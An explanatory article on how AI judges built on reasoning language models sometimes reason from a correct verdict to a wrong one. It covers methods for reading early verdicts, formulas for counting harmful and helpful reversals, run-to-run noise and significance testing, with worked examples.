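# When AI judges reason their way from a correct verdict to a wrong one

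## What does it mean for an AI judge to reverse a correct verdict?

An AI judge is a large language model (the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that evaluates the output of another model. Its verdict might be that an answer is correct, or that answer A is better than answer B. Many judges now write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a final verdict, and the verdict can change along the way. Sometimes the change corrects a mistake, but sometimes the judge has the right verdict early on and reasons its way to a wrong one. Much of AI development now relies on AI judges, so it matters how often this happens and whether they correct more verdicts than they get wrong this way.

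Developers turned to AI judges because open-ended answers are hard to score any other way. A simple program can check whether a sum comes to 42, but not whether a travel article is engaging, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

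### The judge's task

*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), writes judging in its general form as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J receives n candidate answers and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection.

A judge given one answer can score it with a number or mark it "correct" or "incorrect". In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge is told to write a step-by-step analysis and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small judges on marking answers correct or incorrect, with 64,824 judgments for each judge and setting. A judge given two answers picks the better one, and in some versions may declare a tie.

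A judge may also receive a reference answer, a solution already known to be right. In the correct-or-incorrect tests of Laddha and colleagues, every judge saw the question, the reference and the student model's full working, so much of the job was comparing two results. Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, and the attempt it is grading can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths question that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but misjudged when grading other models' answers.

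In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, it kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. Researchers therefore often run each pair in both orders. Here, a reversal means that one judge changes its verdict on the same fixed input after reasoning, so a flip caused by swapping the answers doesn't count.

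### Reasoning traces and token budgets

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers, while an ordinary language model starts on its answer at once. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) explains how it trained a reasoning model by trial and error. The training rewarded correct final answers in the required format and put no constraint on the reasoning. As training went on, the traces grew longer, and accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also suddenly began to write "wait" more often, at points where it stopped to re-examine an earlier step. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described reasoning systems as mainstream.

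Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token budget is the maximum number a model may generate before it must answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one way to enforce such a limit. Users can switch the reasoning on or off, or let it run up to a set length. If it reaches that length, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that time is short and the model must answer now. The model then answers from whatever it has worked out so far. Laddha and colleagues used two budgets, one of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and one of 8,192, enough for ten or more pages of reasoning.

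It was reasonable to expect that writing out its reasoning would make an AI judge more accurate, because checking a proof or a piece of code requires working through it, and a judge that must answer in a single word has no room to do that. In a small early test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. It did so in 6 trials when prompted to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference answer.

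Twenty trials are weak evidence, but a larger comparison had a similar result. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 judges with reasoning on and off and found the reasoning judges about 10 percentage points more accurate. Their verdicts also changed less when the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a remark that 90% of people preferred one of the answers. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read through individual cases and found that reasoning helped most where the verdict depended on explicit checking, as in maths and coding. They also found cases where reasoning made the verdict worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

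A judge's average accuracy can rise even when it reverses many correct verdicts. If it goes from 70 correct verdicts out of 100 to 80, it may have corrected 10 wrong verdicts and reversed no correct ones, or corrected 25 and reversed 15.

### One verdict, four outcomes

In an invented example, an AI judge must mark a student's answer correct or incorrect without a reference answer. The student is told that a shop raises the price of an 80-euro coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and has to work out what the coat costs now. The student answers 80 euros.

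In its trace, the judge first calculates that adding 25% to 80 euros gives 100, and that taking 20% off 100 gives 80. If it stopped there, it would rightly give the verdict "correct". But it then writes "Wait", reasons that a 25% rise and a 20% cut should leave a 5% rise, and arrives at 84 euros. The shortcut fails because the two percentages apply to different amounts, yet the judge adopts it and marks the student wrong.

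If another student had written 84 euros, and the judge had tried the shortcut first and then the full sum, checking again would have changed a wrong verdict to a right one.

To speak of a change at all, one needs two verdicts from the same judge. The early verdict is the one it gives with no reasoning, with a short budget, or when someone cuts its reasoning off. The final verdict is the one it gives after its full reasoning. Each can be right or wrong, which leaves four possibilities:

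| | Final verdict right | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Early verdict right** | Right to right: reasoning leaves a good verdict in place | Right to wrong: a harmful reversal |
| **Early verdict wrong** | Wrong to right: a helpful reversal | Wrong to wrong: reasoning fails to rescue the verdict |

When a judge has only two possible verdicts, every change falls into one of the two reversal cells, right-to-wrong or wrong-to-right. With more options, a verdict can change without being a reversal. A judge picking the best of four answers can switch from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the item in the wrong-to-wrong cell. Laddha and colleagues record a verdict as "undefined" when their software cannot find "correct" or "incorrect" in the judge's output. Their accuracy figures count these verdicts as misses, so accuracy can fall without the judge reversing a verdict.

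"Right" in the table means only that the verdict matches the truth, however the judge reached it. A judge that guesses between two options will have a right early verdict half the time, so some harmful reversals must start from lucky guesses rather than sound reasoning.

### Harmful reasoning and merely wordy reasoning

Researchers use the word "overthinking" for any reasoning past the point of usefulness, whether it only wastes money or also makes the answer less accurate. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It studies models that solve problems, many of which include pictures, rather than models that judge, but the distinction also applies to judges.

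They divide a trace into steps and look for the first correct prefix, which is the shortest opening stretch from which the model gives the right answer if made to answer immediately. This stretch is empty if the model needs no reasoning to answer correctly. Everything after it counts as overthinking. The overthinking is "harmful" if the model's final answer is wrong, and "verbose" if the answer is still right and the extra steps only used up time and computing power.

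In the coat problem, if the judge had reached 80 euros, checked it five more times and then marked the student correct, its trace would be verbose. The trace in which it reasoned its way to 84 is harmful, though it may well be shorter, so length alone is a poor sign of harm. Caldarella and colleagues found that common methods of stopping the reasoning early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind.

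Both kinds of overthinking can come from the same habits. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and Patel (2025) observed that DeepSeek's model tends to ruminate, repeatedly returning to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored. They also found a "sweet spot" in the length of its reasoning, beyond which more reasoning could make its performance worse. Rumination that returns to the original answer only adds length. From here on, "overthinking" refers only to the harmful kind.

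### Knowing which verdict was right

Nobody can call a reversal harmful without knowing the true verdict, and there are two usual ways to establish it.

One is a checkable answer. Laddha and colleagues use a program to compare the student's final answer with the known solution. It compares numbers for simple arithmetic problems, algebraic expressions for harder mathematics, and option letters for multiple choice. Code can be checked with a set of tests. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that automatic checkers failed some correct solutions over minor formatting issues, so they also had a language model grade the solutions and discarded those on which the two disagreed. Such errors could distort a count of reversals, because a judge that corrects itself on a mislabeled item appears to switch from a correct verdict to a wrong one.

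The other way to decide which verdict is correct is to use a human preference label, a record of which of two answers a person liked better. These labels cover questions that no program can check, but people often disagree. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on some older preference collections to between 60 and 70%. Tan and colleagues add that on hard questions people may favour an answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. A "harmful" reversal on such an item may mean only that the judge stopped agreeing with one annotator. Evidence from questions a program can check therefore deserves more weight.

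Most of the material for such studies comes from four collections of test questions. Three began as tests for reward models, which give answers numerical scores for use in training, but researchers also use these collections to test judges.

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has nearly 3,000 prompts in chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer that people have verified; the worse one often has a definite flaw, such as a bug in a program.
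- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly with one right answer among four, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor.
- RM-Bench, from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tests for subtle errors in chat, code, maths and safety (one wrong answer differs from the right one by a single word, "entanglement" for "superposition") and presents each answer in three styles, to find out whether length and formatting sway the result.
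- JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one by the same model.

The reliability of the labels varies even within a single collection. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues verified every maths item by hand. For factual accuracy, they relied on two language models that had to agree, with spot checks by people, so the verdicts treated as correct on those items come largely from other AI judges.

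### Why it matters

AI judges are used to train models as well as to grade finished ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a training stage in which an older Qwen model scores responses against a reference answer and the score serves as the reward. DeepSeek-AI used a model's pairwise verdicts to assemble 66,000 training examples for a reward model. In such systems, a harmful reversal can reward a wrong answer or penalise a right one, and the developer has paid for the additional reasoning that caused it. People who use judges to supervise output they cannot check themselves face a related problem, because the wrong verdict comes with several pages of argument supporting it.

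## How can a judge's early verdict be read before it finishes reasoning?

A judge normally gives only one verdict, at the end of its trace. To compare a final verdict with an earlier one, researchers can switch the judge's reasoning off, give it a tiny token budget, cut its trace short, push it to reason past its natural end, or predict its verdict from the model's internal state. They developed most of these methods on models that solve problems, but they also work on a judge, with a verdict in place of an answer.

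### Switching the reasoning off

A researcher can run the judge on an item with reasoning off, then with reasoning on, and compare the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues did this with three sizes of Qwen3 on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Because each pair of runs uses the same model, a difference in accuracy can't come from one judge being larger or better trained. Comparing the runs item by item also shows how many items fall into each of the four outcomes, such as a right verdict becoming wrong.

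The weakness is that the two verdicts come from separate runs. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a verdict on a borderline item can change between runs even with identical settings. If a judge gets an item right in 80% of runs, the first verdict will be right and the second wrong in 16% of pairs of runs (0.8 × 0.2). In a comparison of one run without reasoning and one run with it, these chance changes would look like harmful reversals. Repeating each setting several times shows how much of the change is due to chance.

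When a model has no switch for turning reasoning off, researchers use workarounds. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes two. With the judge Qwen-2.5-14B, the prompt for the quick verdict included the instruction "Directly output the score. Do NOT analyze, reason, or explain", which changes the judge's instructions as well as its reasoning. With gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers raised the reasoning-effort setting from low to medium, so even the "early" verdict came after some reasoning.

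### Comparing a tiny budget with a large one

A very small token budget should reveal a judge's verdict before it has room to reason. Laddha and colleagues compared budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens, but they also used different prompts. The short prompt asked for one word and told the judge to look only at the student's final answer, while the long one asked for step-by-step reasoning. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also differed for models with a built-in thinking mode. They ran at 0.6 in the long condition, while the short runs used 0, where a model always picks the likeliest token. If one of these models goes from right to wrong, the cause could be the reasoning, the instructions or the sampling.

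The difference in instructions could matter a good deal. A judge with room to check the whole solution may mark it incorrect because of a flawed step, even if the final answer is correct. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so it would count that verdict as an error.

This method also fails on models that always reason before they answer. Three of the 16 judges, all reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, used all ten tokens on the start of their reasoning and never reached a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Getting an early verdict from such a model requires cutting its reasoning short.

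### Cutting one trace short

The judge writes its full trace and gives its final verdict. The researcher then takes the opening part of that trace, adds the marker that ends the thinking and the first words of a reply, such as "The verdict is", and lets the model complete the sentence, which gives a forced answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the trace. A trace of n sentences then gives the answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all of it.

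The cuts don't disturb the original trace. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) started a side branch every 512 tokens, allowed at most 48 tokens for each forced answer, and let the main trace continue. Each forced answer therefore comes from the same line of reasoning as the final answer, which is the method's great advantage over separate runs.

In an invented example, a student has to work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The student answers 47, which is right, so the judge should say "correct". A researcher cuts the judge's trace at five points:

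| Share of the trace | What the judge has just written | Forced verdict | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | There are 33 multiples of 3 | Correct | Yes |
| 40% | There are 20 multiples of 5, and 33 + 20 = 53 | Incorrect | No |
| 60% | Six numbers were counted twice, so the total is 47 | Correct | Yes |
| 80% | The same method gives the right count for 1 to 30 | Correct | Yes |
| 100% | "Wait", "or" must exclude multiples of both, so the total is 41 | Incorrect | No |

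Whether this trace counts as a harmful reversal depends on which early verdict the researcher uses. Comparing the verdicts at 40% and 100% puts the item in the wrong-to-wrong cell, even though the judge had the right total in between. Using the verdict at 60% or 80% reveals the reversal. The verdict at 20% does too, but it was right by luck, because the judge had done only part of the sum by then.

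Checking the verdict at shorter intervals can reveal more changes. In a set of 240 traces, Zhou, Rong and Lin found 5 that went from a correct early answer to a wrong final one, whether they cut the traces every 1,024 or every 512 tokens, and 7 when they cut them every 256.

They also catch more noise. Datta and colleagues found about three "transient answer flips" per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, in which the forced answer changed for at most three sentences and then changed back. They remove these with a rule called hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared at k checkpoints in a row. With k = 2, the rule would delete the brief "incorrect" at 40% in the example. It would also delete the "incorrect" at 100%, which is the judge's actual verdict, because no checkpoint follows it. Anyone using the rule to count reversals should therefore apply it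 only to the early verdicts.

### When a forced answer is only a guess

Cutting a trace short makes the model answer even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested how much this matters by cutting maths traces and asking for the answer in two wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third. Many of the early answers therefore came from the wording of the question rather than from a conclusion the model had reached.

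Smoothing doesn't remove these placeholders, because they can last. In one trace, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, at ten checkpoints in a row before it reached the right one, 46. Mo and colleagues also had two people label 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on something wrong. The model had really settled on that answer in only a quarter of them. The problem is harder to spot with judges, because two guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" will match half the time by chance.

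A forced answer can also depend too heavily on the last thing in the trace. At 90 points where a model had the right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a remark that it had made an error and the answer was something else. Answers forced right after the remark were correct only 32% of the time. When the model kept reasoning, it ended up correct 94% of the time, about as often as without the remark. A checkpoint just after such a passage would suggest that the model had abandoned its answer when it was about to recover it.

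In the 40 traces read for *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer written in the trace often stayed the same even when the forced answer wavered or went from right to wrong. An apparent reversal is therefore worth checking against the text of the trace.

Forced answers can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut maths traces after the first tenth and let the model continue freely eight times from each cut. On 70% of the problems, at least three quarters of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's continuations were right, but its forced answer was right on only 34%. Asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to − 100, the model reached the correct answer, −50, in all eight continuations, but its forced answer was 50. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already has the answer but can't yet state it. However, the continuations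 contain more reasoning, so the model may have worked out some of the answers after the cut. If a judge's early verdict is wrong only because it was forced, a later switch to the right verdict will look as if the extra reasoning corrected a mistake.

Free continuations are still valuable as a companion to forced answers. Zhou, Rong and Lin compare two probabilities at the same point of a trace:

- π, the probability that an answer forced now is right
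- Φ, the probability that the final answer will be right if the model carries on

The difference π − Φ is the accuracy that the judge is expected to lose by reasoning further. The estimate comes from forcing an answer partway through and then sampling several fresh continuations from the same point. If the original trace ended wrong but nearly all the fresh ones end right, the reversal was bad luck. If most of them also end wrong, further reasoning from that point tends to turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

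Setting checkpoints by token count and averaging over the traces still running can also mislead researchers. Easy items tend to finish early, so the remaining ones are harder, and average accuracy can fall even if no answer gets worse. In one test by Zhou, Rong and Lin, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, while the answers in the traces that kept going improved by about the same amount. Following the same group of items throughout avoids this problem.

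All of this requires access to the trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. Providers of commercial models often hide the trace or show only a summary, so researchers mostly use forced answers on open models they can run themselves.

### Pushing the judge to keep going

Cutting a trace short gives a verdict from before the judge would have stopped on its own. One can also let the judge finish, record its verdict, and then make it reason further. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a technique for this called budget forcing. Budget forcing can end the thinking early, as Qwen3's token limit does, or extend it by replacing the marker that ends the thinking with the word "Wait". In the paper's example, a model counting the letter r in "raspberry" was about to stop at 2, but after "Wait" it reread the question and reached 3.

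*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) extends a model's reasoning in two ways. One is to add "Wait" each time the model tries to stop, varying the number of times. The other is to keep adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact length.

With this method, the judge gives its early verdict after ending its reasoning on its own, so the verdict is less likely to be a placeholder. But the extra reasoning is artificial. The judge may change its verdict because "Wait" implies that something is wrong, much as a model may change a finished answer when a user asks it to review it. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off after about six extensions, and that too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops.

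Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, checked whether such side effects explained their results. They ran two reasoning models at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and recorded each change of answer between one budget and the next. They also examined 312 traces that had passed 8,000 tokens without forcing. Beyond 10,000 tokens, these natural traces had 1.31 right-to-wrong changes for every wrong-to-right one, compared with 1.42 in the forced traces. They read 80 right-to-wrong changes and attributed 10 to degraded output. In most of the others, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. Budget forcing evidently doesn't create the effect, but it may exaggerate it somewhat.

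How a model responds to "Wait" also depends on its training. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested budget forcing on different model families and with other keywords in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, and reported that it helps in some cases but not others. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a model trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens kept writing after "Wait", but the extra tokens did not restore the usual gains from longer reasoning. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *J1* that existing judges don't automatically improve when they reason for longer, but a judge trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) does.

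### Predicting the verdict from inside the model

While a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. To build one for a judge, a researcher runs the judge on many items, saves its activations, and labels each set with the judge's final verdict. The researcher trains the probe on some of the items and tests it on the rest. The probe can then predict the final verdict at any point in a new reasoning trace without interrupting the judge.

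*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a very simple probe on yes-or-no questions. It takes the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts and averages them separately for runs that end in "yes" and runs that end in "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The score for a new item is the cosine similarity between its activations and w, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A high score predicts "yes". If the probe works on new items, the activations contained information about the final answer before the model had written any reasoning.

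Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that probes reading a single token did little better than chance on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but probes that combined information from many tokens worked. They compared these probes with forced answers and with a second language model that read the trace so far and tried to name the answer. On easier questions, the probes and the forced answers both predicted the final answer well before the second model could. The agreement between two such different methods makes it more likely that the early answer was real.

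The most basic problem with a probe is that it predicts the judge's final verdict, not the one the judge would give now. If it predicts "correct" at 40% of the trace and the judge ends with "incorrect", the judge may have changed its verdict, or the probe may have been wrong. A probe that predicts whether the final answer will be right doesn't solve this, because it estimates Φ rather than π. Zhou, Rong and Lin give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending right. An answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. More reasoning hurts the first and helps the second, but even a perfect probe of this kind would give the same reading for both.

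The probe may also pick up a word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate and trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. With one small Qwen model, the probe for the candidate was right 97% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, close to chance. But in a different set-up, with a larger model in thinking mode, the final answer was easier to predict than the candidate. Judges seem especially prone to this problem because they may write "correct" and "incorrect", or "A" and "B", many times before they decide.

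Late in a trace, the probe may only be reading what the model has already written. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and at its end. They scored 0.98 at the end but only 0.64 to 0.68 at the three earlier points, about as well as a predictor without access to the activations (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The same caution applies to the simpler method of reading the probability the judge assigns to each verdict word. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons in text first has already decided by the time it gives its verdict, so these probabilities only reflect that decision.

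Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 41 judges. A model processes each token in a stack of layers, and editing the activations could change the verdict at earlier layers than the first one where a probe could read it. A probe's failure to find a verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is still undecided.

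### What each method can show

The five methods differ most in whether they can tie a change of verdict to the reasoning itself:

| Method | What it compares | Can it show that the reasoning moved the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off and on | Two separate runs | On average, if each setting has repeated runs and the prompt and temperature stay the same; not for a single pair of runs |
| Tiny and large budget | Two separate runs, often with different prompts and temperatures | Only if the budget is the sole difference |
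| Forced answers at checkpoints | Several points of one trace | Yes, if the early verdict survives a change of wording; fresh continuations show whether the change was chance |
| Adding "Wait" | The verdict at the natural end and after extra reasoning | Partly, because the word itself may cause the change |
| Probe on activations | A predicted final verdict and the actual one | Not by itself; it needs forced answers or edited activations as a check |

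## How should reversals be counted?

Two rates describe how reasoning changed a set of verdicts. The harmful rate, h, is the share of correct early verdicts that end up wrong, and the rescue rate, r, is the share of wrong early verdicts that end up correct. If 800 of a judge's early verdicts are correct and 40 of those end up wrong, h is 5%.

The same split appears under several names in work on models that revise their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) calls 1 − h the Confidence Level and r the Critique Score. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls r the correction rate and h the corruption rate. He also warns that the "before" and "after" must measure the same thing, so a student's right answer followed by a judge's wrong verdict doesn't count as a reversal.

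### From two rates to a change in accuracy

Let a be the judge's early accuracy and b its final accuracy. A share a of the items starts right, and reasoning spoils a fraction h of them, which costs ah. The remaining share, 1 − a, starts wrong, and reasoning rescues a fraction r of it. The change in accuracy is therefore

b − a = (1 − a)r − ah

The gains and losses cancel when a equals r/(r + h). Longer reasoning raises accuracy when a is below this value and lowers it when a is above it. The formula holds exactly for any set of items on which both verdicts are known, regardless of how the judges reason.

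Suppose a judge has h = 5% and r = 30%, and gives 1,000 verdicts on each of three sets of questions:

| Early accuracy | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts rescued | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 120 | 69% |
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 82% |
| 90% | 45 | 30 | 88.5% |

The break-even point is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%. The judge's two rates are the same on all three sets, but it gains on the two harder sets and loses on the easy one because there it has more correct verdicts to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

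The requirement gets much stricter as early accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich points out that r must be more than 3 times h when early accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times h when it is 95%. At 95%, a judge that changes more than one in 19 of its right verdicts to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

A model can lose accuracy by revising its answers even if it changes only a small share of its right answers to wrong ones. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers without any new information. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points in accuracy. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the larger Llama-3.1-70B changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but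 lost 1.1 points. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the smaller one started at 17% accuracy on GSM8K and the larger one at 89% on BoolQ, so the larger one had far fewer wrong answers to correct and many more right answers to lose.

These models were solving problems rather than judging, but the arithmetic is the same. However, h and r may differ from one set of questions to another. Reitich had one model choose between two answers that another model had written to GSM8K problems. The group with the longest problems had the lowest starting accuracy, 54%, so many wrong verdicts could have been rescued. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 2 points, because the estimated rescue rate was only 4% and the harmful rate 7.5%. The group had just 134 problems, and Reitich chose the grouping after trying six, but the result suggests that wrong verdicts on hard questions can also be hard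 to rescue.

A broader comparison is similarly ambiguous. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged the effect of several correction methods over multiple models. Accuracy rose by 12.7 points from 18.6% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and fell by 1.4 points from 86.5% on GSM8K. The formula predicts this pattern for fixed rates. However, six of the eight methods tested on GSM8K improved accuracy, and the average fell because the other two caused large losses.

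If a model revises its answer many times and h and r stay constant, its accuracy approaches the break-even point, r/(r + h), wherever it starts, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by 1 − h − r. The judge in the table would go from 80% to 82%, then 83.3%, and would level off at 85.7%. In tests of eight models over five rounds, the measured accuracy closely followed such curves. The result is only a rough guide for a reasoning judge, because a single long trace has no separate rounds and its later steps can draw on everything before them.

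### Working backwards from published totals

Many studies report only a and b. Those totals don't show how many reversals went each way, but they do set limits. A harmful reversal must start among the right early verdicts and end among the wrong final ones, so there can't be more of them than either group holds. And if accuracy fell, harmful reversals must account for at least the whole fall. As a share of all items, they lie between

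max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b)

Reitich applies this reasoning to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right answers to 183. GPT-4 must have changed at least 8 right answers to wrong ones. It can't have changed more than 17, because it ended with 17 wrong answers. The harmful rate was therefore between 4.2% (8 of 191) and 8.9% (17 of 191). The rescue rate could have been anything from 0 to 100%, because GPT-4 may have fixed none of its nine original errors or all of them.

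The gap between the two limits equals the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so it is wider for a judge of middling accuracy than for one that is nearly always right. If a judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, harmful reversals could make up between 0 and 20% of all items, and the harmful rate could be as high as 29%.

If a study of two-option verdicts reports accuracy before reasoning (a), accuracy after reasoning (b) and the share of verdicts that changed (c), then harmful reversals make up exactly (c + a − b)/2 of all items. For example, if a judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and 10% of its verdicts change, then 4% of all its verdicts went from correct to wrong and 6% went from wrong to correct.

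### Reversals that reasoning didn't cause

Even an unchanged judge can reverse some of its verdicts when it is run twice. Both runs have the same expected accuracy, so changes from correct to wrong are as common, on average, as changes from wrong to correct. Equal counts can still give very different rates, because the first is divided by the number of verdicts that were initially correct and the second by the number that were initially wrong.

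Imagine a judge that is always right on 860 of 1,000 items, always wrong on 60, and guesses on the other 80. In a first run it gets about 900 right. In a second run, about 20 of the lucky guesses turn wrong and 20 of the unlucky ones turn right. That gives a harmful rate of 2.2% and a rescue rate of 20%, although the judge did nothing differently. A reader who saw only the two rates might conclude that the second run was good at fixing mistakes.

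The size of this noise varies widely between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the items in Arena-Hard, a set of user questions. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9%, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5 to 10% across the two sets of paired answers. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On the items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari counts a move from a win to a tie as a change, so not all of these changes would be reversals.

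The noise can be larger at ordinary temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and on one question 56% did. The test was deliberately hard, with closely matched answers shown in random order, so some of the changes came from the order. A newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged 774 items eight times each, and only 2.3% of its verdicts differed from the majority.

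A judge that reasons can still change its verdict from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61% of the items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

Even at temperature 0, tiny rounding differences can change a token, and these depend partly on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested this by having a model solve 200 maths problems twice. Between the two runs, 16 problems changed between right and wrong when the computer handled 64 requests at once, but only 4 did when it handled them one by one. In another pair of runs, the unchanged model lost 9 right answers and gained 6, so a count that ignored this noise would have shown 1.5 harmful changes for every helpful one.

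A study of reversals therefore needs a baseline made by running the same judge again on the same items in the same mode. It should include repeats of both the short and the long runs. If the long runs use a higher temperature, as some did in the tests by Laddha and colleagues, repeating only the short runs would understate the noise.

Another option is to run the judge many times in each mode and compare the majority verdicts, which should differ mainly on items where reasoning changed the judge's usual verdict. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. That takes a lot of compute when a judge writes thousands of tokens per verdict.

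### Testing whether the losses outnumber the gains

Suppose a judge makes 45 harmful reversals and 30 helpful ones. Chance alone would usually produce some difference between the two counts. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired results, calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if reasoning had no net effect.

The test ignores every item on which the judge was right both times or wrong both times, because those items can't change its accuracy. If reasoning has no net effect, each remaining item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With H harmful reversals and G helpful ones, the test computes

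(H − G)² / (H + G)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. In the worked example, the set with 80% early accuracy had 40 losses and 60 gains, which gives 400/100 = 4.0, just above that threshold. The set with 90% had 45 losses and 30 gains, which gives 225/75 = 3.0. So even with 1,000 verdicts, a drop from 90% to 88.5% isn't enough to rule out chance. Zhang's count for Llama-3.1-70B, 159 losses and 122 gains, gives 4.9, which is also above the threshold. The 9 losses and 6 gains in *Phantom Gains* give 0.6, and a low value is expected there because the model hadn't changed.

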